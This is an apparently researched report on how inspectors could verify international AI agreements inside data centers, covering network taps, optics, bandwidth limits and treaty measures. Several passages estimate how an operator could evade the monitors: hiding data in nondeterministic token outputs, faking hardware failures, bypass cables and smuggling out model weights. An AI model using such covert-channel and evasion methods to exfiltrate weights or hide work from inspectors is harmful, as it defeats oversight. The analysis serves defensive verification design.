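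The resulting rules require shared equipment to stay under seal, and the partner can open it only when the IAEA is present. The IAEA approves and installs all software updates. The equipment has to sign its data before an adversary could change it. The IAEA should also take part in the design from the beginning, since adding authentication later has proved expensive and may be impossible. If an operator's instrument doesn't meet these conditions, the IAEA may still use its data to look for inconsistencies, or may accept the data if other measures can show that it is authentic.

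By these standards, the output of an ordinary switch or network card would be useful only for consistency checks. A switch chip designed with the inspector's participation might qualify as shared equipment, but the operator would have to accept the seals and the control over updates. These are heavy demands for a network in which one failed link can stop a training job. Tolk and Zendel note that sealed equipment causes operational problems when it fails.

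They advise against sharing measurements with an operator who hasn't yet made a declaration, because the operator could adjust the declaration to exploit measurement errors. The same rule applies to the comparison with tapped fibers, so the network cards' log should be complete before the inspector reveals any samples.

The closest nuclear equivalent of a network tap is the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), which Sandia developed with the European Commission. It copies the signal between an operator's instrument, such as a weight scale, and the operator's computer. *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, starts from each side's requirements. The inspector needs a copy that is complete, authentic, meaningful, confidential and identical to the original. The operator wants a device that it can bypass at any time and that never interferes with the signal,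 even when the device fails.

The solution is a small box in the cable, close to the instrument. According to the team's later *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, the operator's wire runs unbroken through the box, so the instrument keeps working if the box loses power. Electronics beside the wire sense the bits, and an isolation barrier prevents anything from going back. A small computer then timestamps, signs and encrypts the copy and sends it to the inspector. The wire and barrier do much the same job as a splitter and an optical isolator on a fiber.

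EDAS worked well in a nine-month trial at the Springfields nuclear fuel factory in Britain (Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, 2017). Two boxes copied data from a barcode scanner and a scale at a portal for uranium cylinders. They recorded 698 barcode events and 663 weighings, all of which matched the operator's records. Over 1,361 events, that means the true error rate is probably below about 0.2 percent. The trial was designed to test usefulness and compatibility with the plant, so it shows that the device is reliable but not that it can withstand a deceptive operator.

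The comparison with AI networks holds best for where the copy is made. EDAS copies the signal before the operator's computer can process it, and the inspector's own device signs the copy. A splitter on a fiber meets this standard, and so would an inspector's adapter between a module and its socket. A copy made by the switch chip does not meet it, and relying on one is more like asking the operator's computer to forward the weight measurements it has recorded.

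A network tap has one advantage over EDAS. EDAS copies the signal from a scale that belongs to the operator, so it would also copy a false weight. An inspector of nuclear material cares about the cylinder on the scale, and the signal is only a report about it. In an AI data center, the signal on the link is part of the activity that the inspector wants to check. If the data were false, the AI chips at the other end would compute with false data.

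The analogy with EDAS is weakest on scale and on the role of the copy. EDAS reads old serial connections that usually carry at most about a tenth of a megabit per second, while a single 200 Gb/s lane is more than a million times faster. EDAS also supplements instruments that the inspectors own, so they can tolerate the operator being able to bypass it. The prototype couldn't detect whether someone had disconnected the operator's cable. On a copper link inside an AI rack, the chip's copy might be the inspector's only direct record of the traffic, and an undetected bypass would leave the inspector without one.

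## Which verification designs depend on fiber inside the data center

Losing access to internal fiber matters only if the verification design relies on internal traffic. Some published designs read only the traffic that enters or leaves the data center. Others copy the traffic between AI chips, and two read no traffic and only limit how much data can flow between groups of chips.

### Fingerprinting the boundary traffic

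Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway device, an active tap that captures all boundary traffic. It sits just behind the point where the operator's front-end gateway decrypts the traffic, so it handles readable packets. The device rewrites headers and retimes packets to remove places where messages could be hidden. Some of the new header values have to be random, since predictable ones would make connections easy to hijack. To stop either side from choosing these values, each side locks in a random number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. It then hashes the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector.

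If the inspector challenges a hash, a secure cluster reruns the declared computation on the data the operator has kept and compares the outputs. This lets the operator show that declared work explains everything that left the building. Cankaya and colleagues say this prevents the results of undeclared work from leaving undetected, but doesn't directly prevent the work itself.

The traffic is surprisingly small. Cankaya scales his chatbot example up to 200,000 GPUs, or just under 800 units of 256, and gets about 600 Gb/s, which a single 800 Gb/s port on NVIDIA's Q3450 could carry. He describes this as the minimum for a data center used only to serve a chatbot at full capacity. Real data centers may send other, bulkier data, and one that trained a model jointly with another site would also exchange gradients with it.

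For his cost estimate, Cankaya therefore assumes 100 times as much traffic, or 60 Tb/s. This would take 150 links of 400 Gb/s, each with two transceivers at $450 each and one FPGA at $5,000, for a total of $885,000. Colossus 1, an xAI data center with 200,000 GPUs, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add just under 0.01 percent to its cost. The estimate covers only parts, not the guards, cameras and inspections needed to stop the operator from running a cable around the taps.

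Co-packaged and linear optics hardly affect this design. When SemiAnalysis models a full transition to co-packaged optics, the front-end network is the one that keeps its pluggable modules. The gateway device receives and retransmits every packet, so it doesn't need spare light from the live link. The splitter that lets the operator see the hashes is on a separate fiber that the two sides install for this purpose.

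Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), leaves the size of the monitored unit to negotiation, so a unit can be smaller than the building. A unit's only outside connections are its tapped front-end links. With one rack per unit, the inspector could tell which rack did what, but the racks could no longer train a model together. Training on thousands of chips requires a unit large enough to include the scale-out network, and taps at the unit's boundary would not capture the traffic inside.

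Another reason the working paper gives for tapping the front-end network, besides its lower volume and tolerance for delay, is that its traffic is easier to interpret. Prompts and answers can be understood on their own, but the tensors that AI chips exchange (large arrays of numbers, such as gradients) only make sense with a record of the computation they belong to.

### Whether boundary taps are enough

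Cankaya argues that, in principle, perfect capture at the boundary would make all other taps unnecessary. An operator running a hidden job has to get instructions in and results out across that boundary. Nobody can reliably stop the instructions, because users can write anything in a prompt. The outgoing traffic is easier to check, since it should follow from the incoming traffic and the declared state of the machines. If a rerun produces different output, the operator has to explain why. Cankaya's working paper adds that the operator has to evade detection every time, because the inspector needs to catch only one violation.

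One objection is that the operator could hide information in ordinary answers. AI chips don't always produce the same output from the same input, because small rounding differences can change which token (a word or part of a word) the model picks next. A rerun has to tolerate these differences, so an operator could use them to carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would escape detection. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, this would total 40 megabits per second (Mb/s), enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They call this a worst case, because it assumes full load and an operator who controls every output.

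Cankaya suggests a benchmark for how much leakage would matter, though he admits it is somewhat arbitrary. It is the bandwidth needed to smuggle out a thousandth of the output of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produces 100 million tokens a second. At 16 to 32 bits per token, that is 1.6 to 3.2 Mb/s. But if the operator can hide 0.1 bits in each declared token, the same cluster could leak 10 Mb/s, three to six times the benchmark. Boundary taps therefore can't keep leakage below his benchmark as long as reruns are inexact.

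Cankaya and colleagues reply that reruns can become exact. Many systems already give bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, software and batch of requests are the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that gives identical results even when the batch changes, reportedly with little loss of speed. If an operator logged these conditions, the inspector would have to tolerate much less mismatch between the original run and the rerun. The operator could still send hidden data, but less of it. For example, the operator of a 200,000-GPU cluster could fake hardware failures in the middle of answers, but could send only about a kilobit a day this way without raising the failure rate above normal.

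Cankaya guesses that strict rules for the format of all outgoing data could reduce the total to around 100 bits per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 2,500 years to leave the building. He stresses that the guess needs testing against real traffic and calls this the most important unknown in judging whether boundary taps are enough on their own.

Another objection is that some valuable results are short. At 100 bits per second, ten kilobytes of text would take 13 minutes to send. Boundary taps might therefore stop an operator from sending out a secretly trained model, but not the model's answer to a secret question. Cankaya and colleagues accept that nobody can close such narrow channels completely, so they propose collecting other evidence of what the chips did, including from taps on the internal network and checks on whether the declared work accounts for the cluster's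 output. They leave open which harmful jobs would need so little outgoing data.

Internal taps are thus a second line of defense in this design, and an inspector who lost them would depend more on exact reruns and on accounting for computing power. The design also requires that data have no other way out of the facility. Cankaya reviewed research on leaks through radio noise, sound and heat, and the fastest demonstrated method he reports carried about 1,000 bits per second over three meters in a laboratory. He considers shielding and jamming adequate, but the facility's physical security would have to include them.

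### Taps on storage links

Storage links connect the AI servers to the machines that hold training data and saved models. Taps on these links would show which datasets a job read, which models it loaded and when it saved a checkpoint (a snapshot of a model in training). Cankaya ranks these taps second in priority, after boundary taps.

Copying all storage traffic would require at least as much storage as the data center already has. The taps would therefore hash everything and leave the data with the operator. A unit of 256 GPUs has 128 storage ports of 200 Gb/s, or 25.6 Tb/s in total, but DeepSeek's documentation of its file system shows that the traffic comes in bursts. Cankaya assumes average use of 6 percent and plans for twice that, about 3 Tb/s per unit, with several units sharing the same processors. The operator would have to avoid using all storage links at full speed at once, which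 the taps could also check.

Cankaya gives the cost as 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the data center's cost in one place and 0.6 to 0.75 percent in another. The parts he lists add up to roughly the lower range if the storage network already has single-mode fiber somewhere along the path, and roughly the higher range if the operator has to replace modules to get it.

A hidden training run would normally need training data and a place to save its progress, so storage taps would make it harder to hide. They could also reveal an undeclared model when a server loads it. But they can't detect undeclared use of a declared model, because the model is already loaded. They would also miss training data that the chips generate themselves and anything a server keeps on its own drives.

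The design needs a little internal fiber. All traffic to or from storage must cross the cables at the storage machines, so the inspector can use splitters there even if the rest of the path can't be tapped. No co-packaged system on sale changes that end of the link.

### Sampling the scale-out network

Of the verification designs, Cankaya's sampler depends most on internal fiber. It has a splitter on every scale-out link and an optical switch that picks one link at random for the inspector to read. His example unit has 256 such links, totaling 204.8 Tb/s, so the optical switch needs 256 inputs and one output.

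A splitter takes the same share of light whether or not anyone is reading it, so the operator can't tell from the live links which one the inspector has selected. After a short recording, the switch moves to another link. Cankaya suggests sampling 0.01 percent of the traffic, or about 20 Gb/s on average, which is equivalent to reading one 400 Gb/s link 5 percent of the time.

The inspector must then check whether a recorded tensor belongs to a declared job. To make this easier, the operator labels each transfer with the job, the type of tensor, the layer of the model and the training step. A secure cluster restarts the declared job from a nearby checkpoint and compares its tensors with the recorded one. A single gradient reflects at least one whole batch of training data, so a few samples can cover a lot of work. If a hidden job produced one percent of the traffic, 300 random samples would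 have a 95 percent chance of including some of it.

Capturing a suspicious tensor is only useful if someone checks it by rerunning the computation, so in practice the number of reruns could limit the inspector more than the number of recordings. The operator can't keep all internal traffic, and a hash is useless if nobody can reproduce the data exactly, so Cankaya suggests that the taps could store the sampled tensors themselves. At 20 Gb/s, that would be about 220 terabytes per unit per day, so the inspector would have to delete most samples quickly or take far fewer.

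Cankaya estimates that the sampling equipment for a $12 million unit costs about $25,000, or 0.2 percent of the unit's cost. The optical switch accounts for $10,000 to $15,000 of this and the FPGA for $5,000. Tapping lower levels of the network could raise the share to 1.5 percent, mainly because the operator may have to replace multimode modules.

The lower estimate is based on one fiber per link. Many current links use eight, four in each direction, and normally spread each packet over all four lanes. The sampler would have to read four fibers at once, for example with four 512-input optical switches that always select the same link. If the price rises in proportion to the number of inputs, the total would be roughly 1 percent of the unit's cost. Cankaya lists multi-lane links as an unresolved question.

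NVIDIA's co-packaged Q3450 could be easier to sample. If the four lanes of each port go to different switch chips, each lane has to carry complete packets, so an inspector could read them one fiber at a time.

Supply could delay the design more than cost could. Cankaya calculates that worldwide coverage would take about 390,600 optical switches, and says this assumes today's stock of AI chips, equivalent to about 15 million of NVIDIA's H100. But at one switch per 256 chips, that stock would need only about 58,600 switches. His total instead matches the equivalent of 100 million H100s that the research group Epoch AI expects by 2027. Even 58,600 is a lot for an industry that made around 10,000 optical switches in 2023 and expected to make a little over 50,000 in 2029, though Cankaya thinks production could grow with demand. He proposes starting with boundary taps and adding storage taps within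 about a year, while manufacturers expand production for the scale-out network.

If the inspector can't reach some of the scale-out fiber, the sample no longer represents all traffic, and the operator knows which links it can use without being sampled. Copies of the traffic from the operator's own chips could cover those links, but they are weaker evidence than a fiber tap that nothing is missing.

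### Taps close to the chip

The network-tap layer that Baker and colleagues describe can operate at several distances from the AI chip. The closest taps would copy traffic between a chip and its memory, or between chips over links such as NVLink. These connections carry terabytes per second and are proprietary or share a package with the chip, so adding taps would require redesigning the hardware. Taps farther out, on network cards, InfiniBand links or switches, would handle about 100 gigabytes per second. Storing all of that would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so even these taps would have to save only a sample of the traffic.

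Baker and colleagues want to log the programs that run on the chips along with the data. A trusted cluster would rerun a random sample of these programs to confirm that each instruction does what the operator claims. It would then try to establish that the chips had executed only the declared code, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. This check could start from the declared code and work out what traffic it should produce, or start from the recorded traffic and work back to the code.

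Taps closest to the chips would give the strongest evidence, and they don't depend on fiber because most of the connections they copy are electrical today. A tap outside the server would miss whatever the chips inside it exchange with each other, so Baker and colleagues suggest that such taps may work better as a supplement to rerunning parts of the declared work than as an independent guarantee. Without accessible fiber, an inspector would have to build even these taps into network cards or switches.

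Losing places to tap the network would not disable Baker and colleagues' whole system, because other layers, such as power readings, don't need network access. Those readings are imprecise, though. Baker and colleagues recommend both network taps and power readings mainly for agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

### Limiting traffic without reading it

A bandwidth limit relies on chips needing to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a MIRI report, illustrates this with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients takes up 1.34 terabytes. A group of chips that holds a copy of the model has to send and receive about that much in every training step. If a step takes ten seconds, that comes to more than 200 gigabytes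 per second. A group of 72 GPUs answering users needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second. A limit between these values would allow the model to serve users but make ordinary training across groups impractically slow.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype with two servers, each containing two older NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while answering text prompts averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, peaking at around 700 kilobytes per second. Loading a model exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for it.

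The tests also included DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for many steps before exchanging results. Synchronizing every 500 steps reduced the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the exchanges because they came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. A hard limit would be less decisive, because at 1 megabyte per second, 10 terabytes would take almost four months to transfer but 100 gigabytes only a little over a day. Judging by its traffic, the unrestricted run probably took less than two hours, so DiLoCo under the limit would have been perhaps 20 times slower.

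The prototype runs as software on the operator's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It also can't distinguish one use of a model from another. They doubt that limits would stop training methods such as reinforcement learning, which mostly generate answers and only occasionally update the model.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology, also restricts the groups themselves. Each group, or pod, can be no larger than needed to serve the largest permitted model. In the company's example, a pod is a rack of 72 GPUs with an outside connection limited to 1 Gb/s in each direction. A router assigns each user's request to a random pod. Pods can't contact each other directly, and web search and other tools have to run outside them.

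The random routing is meant to stop an operator from training a model too large for one pod. In Lucid Computing's example, training a model ten times the permitted size would take 480 terabytes of memory, and a pod has about 30. The operator would have to divide the model into 16 stages on different pods and pass the intermediate results for every token from stage to stage. The company estimates how much slower this would be than unrestricted training:

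slowdown = t × 2 × (S − 1) × b / (f × β)

Here t is the number of tokens a pod could process per second without restrictions (12,000), and S is the number of stages. Each token crosses S − 1 boundaries on the way forward and again on the way back, carrying b bytes (about 32,800) each time. β is the limit of 125 million bytes per second, and f is the share of pods that hold the stage needed next. This share is 1/16, so a message sent to a random pod reaches the right stage only once in 16 attempts. The slowdown is about 1,500-fold, or just under 400-fold if the operator can compress the data fourfold.

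Lucid Computing rounds this down to its headline figure of 350. The figure comes from an appendix that an AI research tool generated, and nobody has built or attacked the system. It also depends on who assigns pods to routers. If the operator could put all pods with the same stage behind one router, every message would arrive, and the slowdown with compression would be only about 25. The appendix therefore recommends that auditors control the assignment and change it regularly.

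Neither design needs to read the light in a fiber, so weak or distorted optical signals don't matter, and both work with encrypted traffic. The inspector must be sure that every link between groups passes through a limiter, which is harder to check if some of the cabling is inside closed racks. But an operator who may not move much data between groups has no good reason to lay fast fiber between them, so any such cable would be suspicious. Both designs suit data centers that have agreed not to train large models, but they don't help an inspector check what happens in a data center that is allowed to train them.

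### One training run, wired two ways

Suppose an operator secretly trains a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 on 9,216 chips. The chips could form 128 groups of 72, each with a full copy of the model, or a single scale-up group about the size of Google's largest TPU pods.

With 128 groups, the standard method of exchanging gradients sends about 341 terabytes over the scale-out network in every step. Cankaya's sampler would record 0.01 percent of that, or 34 gigabytes per step, and none of it would match a declared job. Baker and colleagues' outer taps would also sample this traffic. Each group would have to send about 2.7 terabytes per step, which would take almost six hours at Lucid Computing's limit and a month at the limit Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose. Without a limit, a step would take around ten seconds.

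With low-communication training such as DiLoCo, if the groups synchronized only every 500 steps, Lucid Computing's limit would make the run only about five times slower, because each pod can hold the whole model and the random router no longer interferes. The company says its estimates cover only models too large for a pod. Under the stricter limit from Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the run would still be more than 500 times slower. It is uncertain whether DiLoCo works well with so many groups and such a large model.

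In the single large group, no gradients cross the scale-out network, so the sampler would record nothing from the run, even with a splitter on every scale-out link. A limit on traffic between groups would not slow the run either. Lucid Computing's rule on pod size would forbid such a group unless a permitted model needed it, so the operator would first have to divide it. Taps on the links inside the group could catch the traffic, but in a TPU pod those links are either copper or two-way fibers with little light to spare.

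The boundary and storage taps would capture much the same traffic in both versions. Training data would come in from storage, checkpoints would go back, and the finished model would eventually have to leave the building or serve queries from outside. Cankaya acknowledges that without taps inside the pod, the evidence from the boundary and storage taps would have to suffice. The size of the group matters more to the inspector here than the type of optics in the switches.

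### How much each design depends on internal fiber

The table lists the designs from most to least dependent on reading internal fiber. Costs are shares of the data center's total cost, and a dash means the source gives no comparable estimate.

| Design | What it captures or limits | Internal fiber it needs | If that fiber is out of reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling (Cankaya) | a small sample of scale-out traffic | every scale-out link | the operator can use the untapped links | about 0.2–1.5% |
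| Outer network taps (Baker and colleagues) | samples of traffic between servers or racks | many links, unless the taps are in cards or switches | the copy has to come from the operator's equipment | – |
| Storage taps (Cankaya) | hashes of all storage traffic | one accessible point on each storage path | the inspector loses the record of data and models loaded | about 0.3–0.75% |
| Bandwidth limits (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | the amount of traffic between groups | none to read, but all cables between groups need checking | a hidden cable could bypass the limit | – |
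| Traffic shaping (Lucid Computing) | the amount and destination of traffic between pods | none to read, but all cables between pods need checking | a hidden cable could bypass the limit | – |
| Taps next to the chip (Baker and colleagues) | samples of each chip's traffic | none while these connections are electrical | little changes, but the hardware needs a redesign | – |
| Boundary fingerprints (Cankaya and colleagues) | hashes of everything that enters or leaves | none beyond the front-end links | the main evidence remains, without internal taps as a backup | under 0.01% |

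## What could keep or restore an independent capture point

A treaty could respond to the new optics by setting rules for cabling, modules, link standards or chips, or by relying less on internal traffic. Cankaya proposes some of the measures in the table, and the rest are inferences from how the equipment works. Costs are shares of a data center's total cost unless the table gives another unit.

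| Measure | Origin | Cost | Lead time | Who must agree | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitters at the panels outside co-packaged switches | Cankaya's sampler, applied to these switches by inference | roughly 1% | short for splitters, longer for the optical switches that select a fiber | operator, and switch vendor if it is to keep supporting the network | copper links |
| One network layer kept on pluggable modules | inference | about 1–2% of cluster power | none for a new cluster | operator | copper links and traffic that stays below that layer |
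| Tap-compatible modules at purchase | Cankaya | about 0.1% | the next order | operator and module vendors | copper links and older equipment |
| The same modules as a retrofit | Cankaya | about 1% | depends on module supply | operator and module vendors | copper links |
| A loss allowance for taps in link standards | inference | slightly stronger lasers or better receivers | years | members of several standards groups | copper links and links already built |
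| Monitor outputs in switch chips or optical engines | Cankaya for switch chips, inference for engines | unknown | at least a year before manufacturing | chip designer, package maker and their suppliers | whatever the chip fails to copy |
| Less internal visibility, stronger boundary checks | Cankaya | under 0.01% for boundary taps | probably the shortest | both parties to the treaty | hidden work whose results are short |

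### Splitters on all 144 ports

Fitting splitters to the fiber outside a co-packaged switch requires no change to any chip. Every port on NVIDIA's Q3450 is fixed at four lanes, and each lane has its own fiber in each direction. A port therefore needs eight splitters, and the whole switch needs 144 × 8 = 1,152, each feeding its own monitor fiber.

The pluggable Q3400 needs the same number if it uses the modules NVIDIA lists for connecting to the Q3450. It would need a quarter as many with duplex modules, which put four wavelengths on one fiber in each direction, but NVIDIA would first have to approve those modules for the switch.

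| Every port tapped | Q3450 | Q3400, eight fibers per port | Q3400, duplex modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitters | 1,152 | 1,152 | 288 |
| Monitor fibers | 1,152 | 1,152 | 288 |
| Splices, at two per splitter | 2,304 | 2,304 | 576 |
| Optical switches with 256 inputs | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Co-packaging therefore doesn't increase the number of splitters, but the operator can no longer reduce that number by choosing different modules. The Q3450's management port would need another two to eight splitters, depending on its module.

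An inspector could catch every packet that passes between servers by tapping only the server links. In a two-layer network for 10,368 GPUs, which has 216 of these switches, that would take 82,944 splitters. Putting one set of splitters on every link would take 165,888. Tapping every switch port would take almost 249,000, many of them redundant because each link between two switches would have splitters at both ends.

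The optical switches that select a fiber for the inspector cost more than the splitters. At Cankaya's price of $10,000 to $15,000 each, the 324 switches needed for the server links would cost $3.2 to $4.9 million. That is 0.7 to 1 percent of the cluster's cost, using his price of $12 million per 256 GPUs, which he based on older GPUs. The share would be lower for newer, more expensive GPUs, but their 200 Gb/s lanes would also require amplifiers on the fibers being read.

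Installation could be simpler than the number of splices suggests. NVIDIA's parts list for the Q3450 includes a 30-meter passive fiber cable but no cable with splitters. A factory could splice eight splitters into a similar cable without adding connectors to the live link. Technicians could then tap a port by swapping its cable, which NVIDIA's manual allows while the switch is running. Only that link would go down during the swap. However, the operator would lose NVIDIA's support unless NVIDIA approved the cable.

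### Keeping one layer on pluggable modules

A treaty could require pluggable modules with retimers in the layer that connects servers to the bottom switches. Every packet between servers crosses this layer. The requirement would keep the optical signal clean in both directions and the modules at both ends replaceable.

The main drawback of keeping the bottom-layer switches pluggable is that they would use more power. In the 10,368-GPU network, 144 of the 216 switches are in that layer. Keeping them pluggable would use about 440 kilowatts more than co-packaging them, based on Lambda's figure for the power saved per switch, or about 200 kilowatts more based on Meta's lower measurement. That is 0.9 to 1.9 percent of the roughly 23 megawatts the whole cluster uses.

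A weaker treaty rule could let the switches change but require the servers connected to them to keep pluggable modules with retimers. Servers connected to a Q3450 still have pluggable modules, so the rule would require no change today. It would start to restrict operators once network cards with co-packaged optics were available. It would preserve the cleaned signal only from server to switch, but the light from a co-packaged switch has little electrical distortion anyway.

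Neither rule would help with scale-up traffic on copper inside a rack.

### Tap-compatible modules, bought new or retrofitted

Many older clusters use multimode fiber, which is hard to tap at high speeds. Cankaya proposes replacing it with single-mode fiber and modules, preferably duplex ones. If a path crosses several network layers, only one of them needs the change. For the network between AI chips, he estimates that this would add about 0.1 percent to the data center's total cost if the operator specifies the modules at purchase, and about 1 percent for a full retrofit.

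His parts list supports the retrofit figure. A unit of 256 GPUs needs 512 new transceivers at $585 per pair, which comes to about $150,000, or 1.2 percent of $12 million. His target for the whole tapping system is under 5 percent and ideally under 1 percent, so the retrofit alone would exceed the ideal limit.

The purchase figure looks low. If it covers the same 512 transceivers, 0.1 percent works out to a price difference of only about $47 per pair. But Cankaya also quotes the fiber maker OFS as saying that single-mode transceivers cost 1.5 to 5 times as much as multimode ones on average. Even at 1.5 times, the extra cost would be about 0.4 percent. The price gap may be smaller for the newest modules, and it matters less as the industry moves to single-mode fiber for other reasons.

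The supply of transceivers could limit a worldwide retrofit. Cankaya estimates 200 million for one layer of the network between AI chips, based on the stock of chips expected by 2027. The same method gives 30 million for the stock he describes as current. He cites a forecast of about 71 million modules at 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s for 2026, so even 30 million would take a large part of a year's production. Splitters are much less of a problem. China Mobile alone was expected to need about 200 million over three years, though for telephone and internet networks.

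A retrofit of this kind does not help with a co-packaged switch such as the Q3450, which already uses single-mode fiber and has no data modules to replace.

Purchasing rules could go further than Cankaya's proposal by setting a minimum transmitter power, limiting the number of connectors on each path and requiring the vendor to support links with approved splitters. These conditions would give the inspector a more readable signal than a requirement for single-mode fiber alone. They would be easiest to enforce before an operator signs a large order, when vendors still have a reason to compete on them.

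### A loss allowance in link standards

Standards groups could reserve part of each link's loss budget for a tap. A spliced 90/10 splitter weakens the live signal by 0.76 dB, so the loss limit for a 500-meter link would have to rise from 3 dB to about 3.8 dB. Transmitters would have to send 19 percent more light, or receivers would have to work with correspondingly less.

The optical loss allowance would have to be reserved explicitly for taps, because connectors could otherwise use up any extra margin before an inspector installed one. Stone, an engineer at Meta, has asked for a loss limit of up to 4 dB to make room for optical backplanes.

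Such a requirement would come very late for 200 Gb/s lanes. In July 2026 the draft Ethernet standard was at version 3.2, and the task force was preparing to ask for more time to finish it (D'Ambrosia, 2026, *IEEE P802.3dj Task Force Opening Report*). Vendors were already selling equipment with 200 Gb/s lanes.

A divisive requirement could also fail to win enough votes. In the March 2026 ballot, 99 members voted for the draft and 29 against (Law and D'Ambrosia, 2026). That was 77 percent approval, and the rules require 75 percent. The ballot would have failed if four supporters had switched sides. Approval rose to 86 percent in August, but members still submitted 185 comments (D'Ambrosia, 2026).

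The next generation of links offers a better opportunity to add a tap allowance. IEEE 802.3's *400Gbps/lane Signaling call for interest* began work on links of up to 500 meters with 400 Gb/s lanes. In June 2026, the study group approved objectives that include a 400 Gb/s link over one pair of single-mode fibers (IEEE 802.3, 2026). Tapping that link would require only two splitters. The group had not yet begun drafting the standard, so states could ask companies whose engineers have votes to propose the allowance. States would have to ask soon, because IEEE 802.3 (2026) warned in March that companies were already developing equipment at this speed without a standard.

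An Ethernet standard would not cover every AI network. The Q3450 uses InfiniBand, which has its own trade association and specification, and NVIDIA controls NVLink. Optical scale-up links built to the OCI specification would need a separate allowance.

### Monitor outputs in switch chips and optical engines

A treaty could instead require vendors to build traffic copying into their products. This could capture traffic that no external splitter can, including traffic on the copper links inside racks. But this option depends most on the vendor, because only the vendor can modify a proprietary switch chip.

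An output in the optical engine would involve even more companies. For Lightmatter's co-packaged switch tray of October 2026, Lightmatter supplies the optical engines and lasers, SENKO supplies fiber connectors, and the contract manufacturer Flex helped develop the tray. Extra monitor fibers would change the engine, its package and the front panel, so all three companies would probably have to revise their parts. Lightmatter presents the tray as a production validation system, so the partners are already testing whether they can manufacture the design in volume.

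More than 20 companies belong to an initiative on open silicon photonics within the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs. Treaty drafters could propose a monitor output there instead of negotiating with each supplier, although members would not have to adopt it.

This approach also goes against what verification researchers have preferred so far. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop of about 40 people. They largely agreed on using devices outside the chips that an operator can add to an existing data center, with a separate cluster to check the declared work, so that neither side would have to trust the other's chips. A monitor output in a switch chip would make that trust necessary again, whereas a fixed optical coupler would mostly avoid it.

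Racks with copper links may still need a monitoring device close to the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses adding a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in less than two years and then retrofitted to existing chips. The processor would monitor the chip instead of the network, and both sides would have to trust its enclosure and electronics.

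### Less internal visibility and stronger boundary checks

The parties could also accept that some internal traffic can't be captured. Cankaya lists this as his first option for links that are hard to tap. He argues that the loss is limited because boundary and storage taps still capture a job's instructions, inputs and outputs. The inspector would lose direct measurements of the numbers that chips exchange during the job.

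Cankaya writes that the worst case is arguably a secret job that fits entirely within one copper rack. He notes that future racks could be large enough to train what counted as a frontier model in 2026.

Boundary taps also need the least development. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, with parts costing less than the team's time. They haven't yet tested the complete design.

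A treaty could combine boundary taps with limits on how much data may pass between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart think such limits would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access. The inspector would not need to see the operator's code. Such limits don't help in a data center that may train large models, so the parties there would have to accept more uncertainty or rely on exact reruns and measurements of computing power.

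### When each decision has to be made

The Q3450's history shows how early a requirement has to come. NVIDIA published its first manual for switches based on the same generation of chip in September 2024 and announced the co-packaged version in March 2025. According to the manual's revision history, NVIDIA added the Q3450 in November 2025 and the switch's cabling in May 2026. Lambda had engineering samples in June and announced its production network in November.

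Production came 20 months after the announcement and 26 months after the first manual. NVIDIA must have settled the chip's main features before writing the manual. A treaty signed in March 2025 would therefore have come too late to add a monitor output to the switch chip in Lambda's network, and probably too late for the optical package. But it could still have changed the cables and the modules in the servers.

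NVIDIA plans to release its Feynman generation in 2028. If the first Feynman systems started production work in December 2028 and followed the Q3450's schedule, the manual would appear in October 2026. Drafters who want a monitor output in those chips may already be too late. This extrapolates from one product, and an AI chip with new optics could take longer than a switch.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that hardware-based measures in general have to deal with equipment already in place. A treaty could require monitor outputs in future products while using splitters and boundary taps in existing data centers. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access, such as inspections, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspections would need to be stricter for operators who bought their equipment just before the rules took effect, because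 otherwise operators would have a reason to stock up before then.

### Secrecy, espionage and reliability

An operator's strongest reason to refuse taps is that they bring a rival's electronics close to model weights and customer data. Cankaya's main reply is that the inspector receives only hashes, which the operator can see and recompute.

Even valid hashes could carry a hidden message through their order or timing. Cankaya would therefore keep the hashes in the order of the original traffic and send them in batches at regular intervals. Cankaya and colleagues' design also passes the hashes through a timing device that the operator controls. An inspector could still try to guess a short message by hashing many possibilities and looking for a match. To prevent this, the tap would divide the data so that each hash covered too many possible contents to guess.

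These replies work less well for samples of internal traffic, because the operator normally deletes that data and can't recompute its hashes. Cankaya suggests splitters on a tap's incoming lines as well, which would give the operator its own copy. But this would further weaken an already weak signal and reveal which fiber the inspector was reading. The operator's copy would have to stay sealed until the operator had completed its log.

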